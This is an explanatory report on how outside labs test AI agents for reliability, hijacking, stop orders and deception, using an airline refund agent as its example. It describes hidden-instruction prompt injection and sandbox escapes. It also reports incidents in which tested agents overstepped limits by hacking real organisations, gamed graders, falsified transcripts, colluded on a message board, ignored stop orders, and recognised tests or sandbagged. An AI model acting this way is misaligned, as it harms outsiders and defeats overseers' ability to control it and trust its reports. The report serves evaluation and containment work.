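### Hostile emails and harmful requests

Fraudsters can write to the refund agent, so the lab tests for what CAISI calls agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in emails, websites or code so that an agent reading them will carry them out. A test email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send a refund to a new card. The agent fails if it takes any step towards following the instruction, even if the payment does not go through.

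*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions in the company's automated tests.

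An attack success rate of 0.21 per cent may still be too high for an inbox that anyone can email. If each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent 1,000 emails would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the airline might notice 1,000 strange emails, but the calculation shows why NIST recommends measuring attacks over repeated attempts and adapting them to the system under test.

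Sometimes the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. A man might ask the refund agent for his former partner's itinerary, for example. Refusal tests check whether the agent declines such requests in its actions as well as its words. The agent also fails if it refuses a harmless request, such as a passenger asking for her own itinerary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, in prompts designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results give the airline almost no evidence of how an agent would handle requests for itineraries.

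### Dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm an agent could do if someone directed it to, so a higher score means a more dangerous agent. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by having it attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

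The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. They also noted that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing the attack therefore shows that a model can break into a small, weakly defended system, but not that it can break into a well-guarded one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar limit. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion. No score counts as failure in itself, so a government or developer has to decide in advance which score should trigger action.

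A lab can also test for deception and other misaligned behaviour, such as when an agent uses forbidden means to reach its goal or gives a false account of what it did. UK AISI asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems and gave them clear rules for the task. All five tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

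For the refund agent, the lab would compare the agent's messages to passengers and supervisors with the log of its actions. If the agent reports an identity check it never made, it fails, even if the passenger was owed the money. The lab can use the log to prove that the statement was false, but not to tell whether the agent meant to deceive or made a mistake.

### Errors, stop orders and other agents

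Recovery tests check what an agent does after something goes wrong. For example, a payment service might send a refund but time out before confirming it. An agent that retries immediately will pay twice, so it should check the payment record first. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have recovery procedures that they don't publish. Still, a lab will often have to ask whether a payment can be reversed at all before it can test whether the agent can reverse it.

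The lab also tests whether a supervisor can stop the agent. In a stop test, the supervisor orders a halt partway through a batch of refunds, and the agent fails if it makes another payment. It also fails if it obeys a forged order, because otherwise any customer could shut down the refund service by email. Biyani and colleagues show that passing both parts is hard. When models had no way to check who had sent an order, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake orders planted in files. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of them, but it disobeyed 47.5 per cent of genuine orders on the same set of tasks. In most cases of disobedience across all seven models, the agent silently carried on working.

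When the researchers gave the models a tool for verifying signatures, Qwen's failure rate on those tasks fell to 11.7 per cent. A lab should therefore test the refund agent with the airline's real procedure for stop orders. It should also be careful about using such tests to predict how the agent will behave in service. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that shutdown experiments use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in real use.

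Finally, agents that behave well alone may fail when they work with other agents. If the airline adds a second agent to screen for fraud, each may assume the other has checked the passenger's identity. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the main risks, and research cited in *EAIR* (2026) found that safeguards on individual agents do not prevent such problems.

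In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents sharing systems went beyond their assigned tasks only when the forbidden action was listed as an option, and competition between them drove this behaviour. Blocking those actions in software prevented the harm they would have caused, but an agent could still misreport its own state. A lab therefore needs to run the agents together and check their reports to one another against the logs.

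### Choosing the tests

No lab can run every kind of test on every agent. Kalkar and colleagues would decide what needs outside testing by asking how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how much the agent does without supervision, and how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They would also consider whether the agent uses sensitive data, whether people can challenge its decisions, and whether existing oversight already covers it.

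A single risk score can hide rare but serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the share of runs with a violation multiplied by the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium and 1 for serious. An agent that commits minor violations in 10 per cent of runs scores 0.025, and so does one that commits serious violations in 2.5 per cent. Most airlines would much prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning. A lab should also report each serious violation individually.

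A lab can start with the kinds of action available to the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes four that have real consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The refund agent does three of the four. Each payment is limited to $300, but if the agent handles 2,000 claims a day, a systematic error could cost up to $600,000 in a day. The airline may recover some of that money, but it cannot undo the disclosure if the agent sends a passenger's itinerary to a stalker.

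On that basis, the lab might choose these five tests:

| Test | What the lab does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | Sends typical claims in several wordings and repeats each one | A wrong amount or recipient, a valid claim refused, or a different result on a repeat |
| Limits of authority | Sends a valid claim for $450, which the agent could pay in two parts | Splitting the payment, or paying without an identity check |
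| Hostile emails | Hides orders in messages and attachments, and revises them after each failed attack | Any step towards obeying, including sending out another passenger's details |
| Payment faults | Makes the payment service time out after the money has gone | A second payment, or a false message to the passenger |
| Stop orders | Issues a genuine order during a batch and plants a forged one in an email | Any payment after the genuine order, or a halt caused by the forged one |

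In all five, the lab would compare the agent's messages with the logs, which is also a basic test for deception. Benthall and Clark recommend testing the process from end to end and checking critical details, such as card numbers, where they enter and leave the system. That would help the lab tell whether a wrong refund came from a misread email or a misapplied fare rule. The lab could accept a higher error rate if a supervisor had to approve every payment and really checked each one.

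A lab that ranks tests by severity may neglect unauthorised actions that cause no direct safety or privacy harm. Tasks involving such actions accounted for 36.6 per cent of the cases of overstepping in Zhang and colleagues' study, and a lab that looked only for damage would miss them. An airline, for example, has good reason to care if its agent ignores instructions, even when nobody loses money.

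### When a result expires

Any change to an entry in the boundary may make the result out of date. A new model version should void all five tests, because an upgrade can improve one property and weaken another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one set of tests, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its visible reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. An airline that read this reasoning to catch misconduct would have a weaker safeguard after the upgrade.

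Rewriting the agent's instructions should also void the test result. Cartagena and Teixeira compared neutral instructions with versions that stressed safety or tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A manager who adds a line telling the refund agent to use all its tools may therefore change its behaviour more than a software update would.

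A new tool lets the agent take actions that nobody has tested. If the agent gains the ability to rebook flights, the lab should add rebooking tasks and repeat the tests of authority, hostile emails and faults. Wider permissions also add risk, even if the software stays the same. If the airline raises the refund limit from $300 to $3,000, a single error can cost ten times as much, fraudsters have more reason to attack, and the earlier tests don't cover claims between the two limits.

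Changes in the setting can also require new tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to a different workflow, customer base or jurisdiction. If fare rules changed, the lab would need to retest whether refunds are correct. If the service opened to French speakers, most of the tests would need new emails.

Repeating every test after each small change would be too expensive. Most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with renamed fields and new date formats, so a short check is probably enough after those changes. The lab and the airline should agree before testing starts on which changes need only a short check. They also need the supplier to promise to announce changes, because the airline may not notice a model update otherwise.

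### How broad the remit should be

The refund agent would fall far outside a remit limited to catastrophic risk. To cause the $1 billion of damage specified in Anthropic's draft bill, it would have to make more than 3.3 million wrong payments of $300 each. People in the field disagree about whether labs should spend time on such agents.

Some organisations choose a narrow scope. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests as covering areas critical to national security and public safety. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) ties outside assessment to thresholds for severe harm, such as substantial help with making weapons, and to the safeguards against such harm.

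The best argument for this approach is that expertise is scarce. The Forum noted in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If expertise is that limited, it makes sense to use it first on irreversible harms. A wrong airline refund is less urgent because the airline can correct it, and its own accountants may well find it.

Kalkar and colleagues fear that narrowly focused labs would be of little use to anyone but developers. They want labs to cover much more, including reliability, accessibility, effects on work, sustainability, and who gains and who loses from a system. Some of these subjects suit a lab better than others. A lab could measure whether the refund agent rejects valid claims more often when passengers write poor English, but it has no agreed way to score whether the agent's effect on jobs is acceptable.

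The two sides partly agree. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many systems need no independent check, and they would let lawmakers decide which risks justify one. They also cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse.

The scarcity argument is also weaker for agents like this one. Testing how the agent handles refunds mostly requires people who know fare rules and payment systems, not specialists in biological weapons. The two kinds of work compete mainly for experts in hijacking attacks. The field can therefore test for everyday harms without neglecting catastrophic ones, as long as each lab takes on only the risks it has the skills to test.

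## How an agent test is run and kept contained

To find out whether the airline's refund agent will split a valid $450 claim to get round its $300 limit, the lab plans the test, chooses tasks, builds a simulated airline, sets up the agent, runs it many times, grades the results, reads the transcripts and writes a report. Throughout, the lab also has to stop the agent from reaching real bank accounts or other people's computers.

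### From the plan to the simulated airline

The lab first turns the airline's rules and the evaluation boundary into a dated plan. Such plans are often worded too loosely. If the plan defines failure as any single payment above $300, an agent that pays $300 and then $150 will pass, despite paying $450 in total. The lab and the developer may also make different assumptions about the set-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes a serious lapse partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environment, about whether that environment had internet access.

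The lab creates tasks by taking real claims from the airline, removing personal details and working out the correct outcome for each. Some claims should fall just below $300 and some just above. When a task is faulty, it is usually because it has no permitted solution. For example, if the simulated supervisors never reply, the agent has no permitted way to pay the $450. A staff member should complete every task by the permitted route before any agent tries it.

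Engineers then build a copy of the airline. They invent passengers and bookings, set up an inbox and a payment service that records payments without moving money, and write a script to play the supervisors. They can return the copy to the same starting state before every run, but they can't reset anything outside it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that left accounts and instructions on the public internet, where agents in later runs found and used them.

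Invented details can also match real ones. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a simulated medium-sized company built to test whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that no real organisation has the name it invents, but this time it missed a little-known website that used the name.

### Elicitation and repeated runs

Before the scored runs, engineers decide how to set up the agent. To elicit its full ability, they try different instructions, tools, scaffolds and time limits on practice tasks, then freeze the configuration that works best. For the split-payment test, the lab should mostly leave the airline's set-up alone, because it wants to see ordinary behaviour. Elicitation matters much more if the airline also asks whether a dishonest employee could use the agent to steal.

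Outsiders are especially likely to get elicitation wrong. The developer knows which tools and instructions suit its model, while the lab may have only a few days with it. A weak scaffold or a small budget can make a capable agent look harmless, and the score alone won't show whether the agent lacked ability or the lab set it up badly. A developer's safeguards can have the same effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested that model, it refused some test prompts or Anthropic's filters passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have scored the wrong model.

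OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Using the public ChatGPT product's instructions and scaffold (the software around the model) could cut the rate of this behaviour more than 100-fold. The test measured the model's tendencies rather than its skill, but a lab that tested only the public version could easily have missed the behaviour.

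Time limits can also hide problems. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic (2026) examined seven test runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A lab that stopped every run after an hour would probably have seen much less.

With the configuration frozen, the lab runs each task many times, because a few attempts can mislead, and logs every run. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the kind of 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 later faced in three of ten attempts. If that was its true success rate, a lab that made only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no success (0.7³ = 0.34). Crashes and connection errors are the usual problems at this stage. The lab should report them separately, because counting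 them as failures makes the agent look worse and leaving them out without saying so can make it look better.

### Grading the outcome and the conduct

The simplest way to grade a run is by its final state. A script compares the payment and booking records with the correct outcome and returns a pass or a fail. If the agent pays the passenger $300 and then $150, she has what the airline owes her, so the run passes. Grading by conduct also checks the steps the agent took, and the same run fails because no supervisor approved the claim. The lab needs both grades, since an agent can also follow every rule and pay the wrong amount.

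Final-state grading has already rewarded agents for cheating. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had used a flaw in its testing interface to access the original package. The agent copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

A less clear-cut case is BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions for agents. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports that in 11 of 1,266 problems, the model's answer came from benchmark materials instead of research. Nine of the answers had leaked onto public websites. In the other two cases, the model worked out that it was facing a benchmark, identified which one and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder adds that the model tried the same approach on 16 other tasks and failed for technical reasons. Anthropic did not treat this as misalignment, but the 11 answers didn't measure research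 skill. Correcting for them lowered the score only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

Simple rules can grade some conduct, such as whether approval came before payment. Labs often use a judge model for questions that need interpretation, such as whether a message misled the passenger, though these models also make errors. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes tools that apply a strict written rubric at points along an agent's work, explain each verdict and store it in an audit trail. So far NIST has demonstrated the tools on citations in research reports, so a lab would have to write and check its own rubric for refunds. A rubric that is too rigid may fail an agent that asked a supervisor for approval by email instead of through the approval form.

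Staff then read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent wrote and did. They should read the transcripts of every serious failure and a random sample of passes, correct any wrong grades and list faults in the test itself. The number of transcripts makes this difficult. Irregular, which typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, considers manual review necessary but insufficient.

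The lab's report brings together the plan, the configuration, the scores and the corrections. Testers can go wrong by claiming to know what an agent believed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that the July claim had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. The lab can safely report that the refund agent paid $450 in two parts and wrote that this was within its limit.

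### Faulty tasks

Even widely used tests contain many errors. The airline tasks in τ-bench are one example, and ExploitGym may be another. Before July 2026, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some may simply have been too hard, but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites an estimate from the benchmark's authors, passed on by METR, that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be solved as intended.

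The environments in which developers train agents have similar faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review in spring 2026 flagged more than 10 per cent of the company's training environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that rewarded cheating. Anthropic put them back into use only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed an automated warning, which kept faulty environments in training for longer.

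Some repairs are straightforward. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every cybersecurity task is solvable in principle. UK AISI is adding similar checks after finding that, in some of its runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. A faulty task can therefore push a persistent agent to look for a way around the rules, as well as lower its score.

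### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of several models, including a research model it did not plan to release. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

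Agents had already misused this service during training in May and June to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board. Testing resumed once staff had rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating what the agents did next. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount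 of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but the published version of ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended method, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's own version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to disrupt the transfer of private data.

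Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI linked the two events the next day. It had software for monitoring models' reasoning but had not used it in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused some training and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

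The incident also showed that transcripts can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. In the refund test, the lab should therefore compare the transcript with the payment service's records and make sure that the agent cannot edit those records. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

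### Incidents at outside testers

Validation labs can learn even more from incidents at outside testers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved environments built by Irregular, an outside tester. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

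In one incident, the model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

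The first review missed some transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged and found no other cases as severe.

Other developers also had trouble with Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) said that its models had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake by its testing partner. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies that partner as Irregular. When several developers rely on one tester, an error in a single environment can affect all of them.

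UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

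The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through unusual network traffic. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and is now adding it. It is also tightening network controls and requiring staff to justify any internet access.

METR has a better record so far. In August 2026 it said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

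### What containment requires

A lab has a duty to contain the agents it tests, even when a developer supplies the model. Testers often switch off safeguards that would otherwise protect people outside the test, who have not agreed to take part. Newer models are still not cautious enough to test without containment. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

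Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers until the testers had agreed to new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

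The rules also cover the wording of prompts. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of a simulation.

The lab should separate the limits of the test from the limits of the job so that it doesn't give away the answer in the refund test. It should forbid any contact with systems outside the simulated airline, but describe the $300 limit exactly as the airline does.

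Monitoring is harder in cybersecurity tests than in the refund agent's test. According to Irregular, ordinary monitors flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. One of the monitors that Anthropic tried on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. For the refund agent, the lab can simply stop the run at any attempt to connect to the outside world.

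The lab must also keep intruders out. In March 2026 thieves stole a METR access key and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many odd errors. It has since added spending alerts where it can, hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

### Realistic or sealed

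A sealed environment protects outsiders but can make a test less informative. Irregular argues that some cybersecurity tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If the model has no such access, a lab may underestimate what it could help a criminal do. Obvious fakes can also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic has nonetheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes further cases of unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic cut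 off access even though it found minimal real-world effects.

This is a sensible default, because most of the harm in these incidents depended on agents reaching the open internet. It can make tests of web-browsing agents less realistic, since a saved copy of a website may not respond to a purchase or a login as the real one would. Anthropic will consider exceptions for outside testers who can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

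Sealing a sandbox is also difficult. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. An outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, though Anthropic rated the episode low in severity. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

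The refund agent is one of the easier agents to test in isolation. The lab can copy the inbox, booking system and payment service it uses, so live internet access would add little. An agent that shops on strangers' websites is harder to isolate. A lab could do most of the testing on copies of those sites, then ask a few shops for test accounts and block every other site.

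## How much a test result can establish

Suppose the lab runs its split-payment test 300 times, and the refund agent never pays more than $300 on a claim without a supervisor's approval. The airline would like to conclude that the agent never will. How close the test comes to showing this depends on the number of runs, how much the test claims differ from one another, and whether the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

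### What 300 clean runs prove

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a worse agent would have a smaller chance. So 300 runs without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. The usual shortcut for estimating this bound, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of failure-free runs.

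The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, which is not the lab's best estimate. But the lab has not ruled out a rate near 1 per cent, at which an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 times daily. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, so the bound depends heavily on whether the lab counts a doubtful run as a failure or a crash.

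Labs can't practically establish very low failure rates with this kind of testing. To show that an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day fails less than once a year, a lab would need about 11 million runs without a failure. The airline would do better to have the payment service add up everything paid on a claim and block any payment that would take the total above $300, unless a supervisor approves it. Engineers can check that rule by reading the code, and it holds however the agent behaves.

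### Ten runs of the same task

The rule of three works only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Suppose the lab wrote just 30 claims and ran each one ten times. If the agent handles a claim correctly on the first run, it will probably do so on the other nine, so those runs add less evidence than nine new claims would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. A correlation of 0 means the runs are unrelated, and 1 means they always turn out the same. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing the 300 runs by 5.5 gives about 55 effective trials, so the same clean record now gives an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The airline could then face up to about 550 failures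 in 10,000 tasks.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A lab cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because the results do not vary. It can instead use a figure from similar tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, or report a range. For the 30 claims, the bound is about 2.8 per cent if the correlation is 0.2 and about 10 per cent if it is 1.

Extra runs of the same tasks soon add little. At a correlation of 0.5, five runs of each claim give 50 effective trials, ten give 55, and the total can never exceed 60. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Government institutes ran two agents ten times on each of a set of hacking tasks, and the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

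A lab with money for more runs should therefore usually spend it on new claims. Varying the tasks also helps because, as NAAIMES notes, items with a shared quirk can distort the whole result. For example, if one employee writes all 30 claims, every claim may state the amount in the first line. NAAIMES also recommends calculating before the test how many items the lab needs to detect a difference of the size it cares about.

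### What an average hides

Repeated runs are the only way to find out whether an agent handles the same claim the same way each time. Two agents can both average 90 per cent and still differ in how often they succeed on all eight runs of a task. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the other half, the chance is 58 per cent, the average of 100 per cent and 0.8⁸.

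The airline would probably prefer the second agent, and not only because 58 is more than 43. Once the lab has identified the harder half of the claims, the airline can send those to a supervisor and let the agent handle the rest. It can't do this with the first agent, whose failures are spread evenly.

For dangerous capabilities, as for hostile emails, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises use this measure. An agent that completes an attack 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and almost no chance of doing so in all ten. On one of their two sets of hacking tasks, one agent passed some runs and failed others on 45 of 79 tasks, and the other agent did so on 39. A report that gives only "the success rate" of such an agent does not show how likely it is to succeed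 at least once in a series of attempts, or every time.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

More runs narrow the range around whatever the test measures, but that may not be what the customer wants to know. NAAIMES distinguishes two ways this can happen: a test lacks construct validity if it doesn't measure the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure, and it lacks external validity if its results don't hold in real conditions. For example, a lab that ran 30,000 tidy, well-spelled claims could measure very precisely how the agent handles such claims without establishing how it handles messy or misspelled ones.

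Seah and colleagues give an example of the first fault. Canadian researchers compared how two agents behaved in Farsi and in English. When the user's own request was harmless, the agents appeared safer in Farsi, even with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But they also failed to operate their tools much more often in Farsi. The researchers concluded that the agents were no more cautious in Farsi, only less able to do what the attacker asked. They expect the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. If an airline relied on such a result to offer its refund service in a new language, a model upgrade could remove the protection.

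The same exercise also had problems with realism. A simulated search tool for the code-hosting site GitHub did not accept the search terms that work on the real site, and agents kept using them. Their failures on those tasks were therefore partly due to flaws in the simulation.

Leaked test material, by contrast, makes an agent look better than it is. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions, or just on its format, may score higher than it would on new ones. Test material leaks easily, as it did when BrowseComp answers appeared on public websites. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private. For the refund agent, the lab can write new claims for every round of testing with little effort, but a benchmark that took experts a year to build is much harder to replace.

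### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike the faults above, it may undermine a result by leading the agent to change its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently once in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which two UK AISI researchers co-wrote, is the most careful recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It covered 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect discrimination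 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. Labs now test models stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, so they should probably expect more awareness.

The choice of method affects these scores and can change which model appears most aware. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Results also depended on which model had taken part in the real conversations. This accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings of the real transcripts, when ideally it would have accounted for none. All the judges found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

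Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evidence that some models do act on it. Removing their awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common. Because researchers changed the awareness itself, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

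Estimates of how often models mention a test in their written reasoning vary widely. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental model. Li and colleagues cite a rate of up to a third for Sonnet 3.7 in tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. The difference for Sonnet 3.7 presumably reflects the tests used, since a staged dilemma is easier to spot than an ordinary task. These rates are also minimum estimates of how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without writing about it.

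Clean runs can establish much less if the agent recognises even some of the tests. Suppose, as a worst case, that the refund agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 per cent of them. Only 60 of the 300 runs would then be evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If it recognised every test, the 300 runs would provide no such evidence. The lab can't simply correct for this because it doesn't know the real percentage.

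Awareness that a test is simulated can also make an agent look worse. In the English tasks, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. One agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real, but nobody can tell from the transcript.

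### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a lapse in conduct, because a model that deliberately fails a hacking test gets the same low score as one that can't hack. It matters more in a test where a low score clears the model for release than in the refund test, where a poor score would keep the agent out of service.

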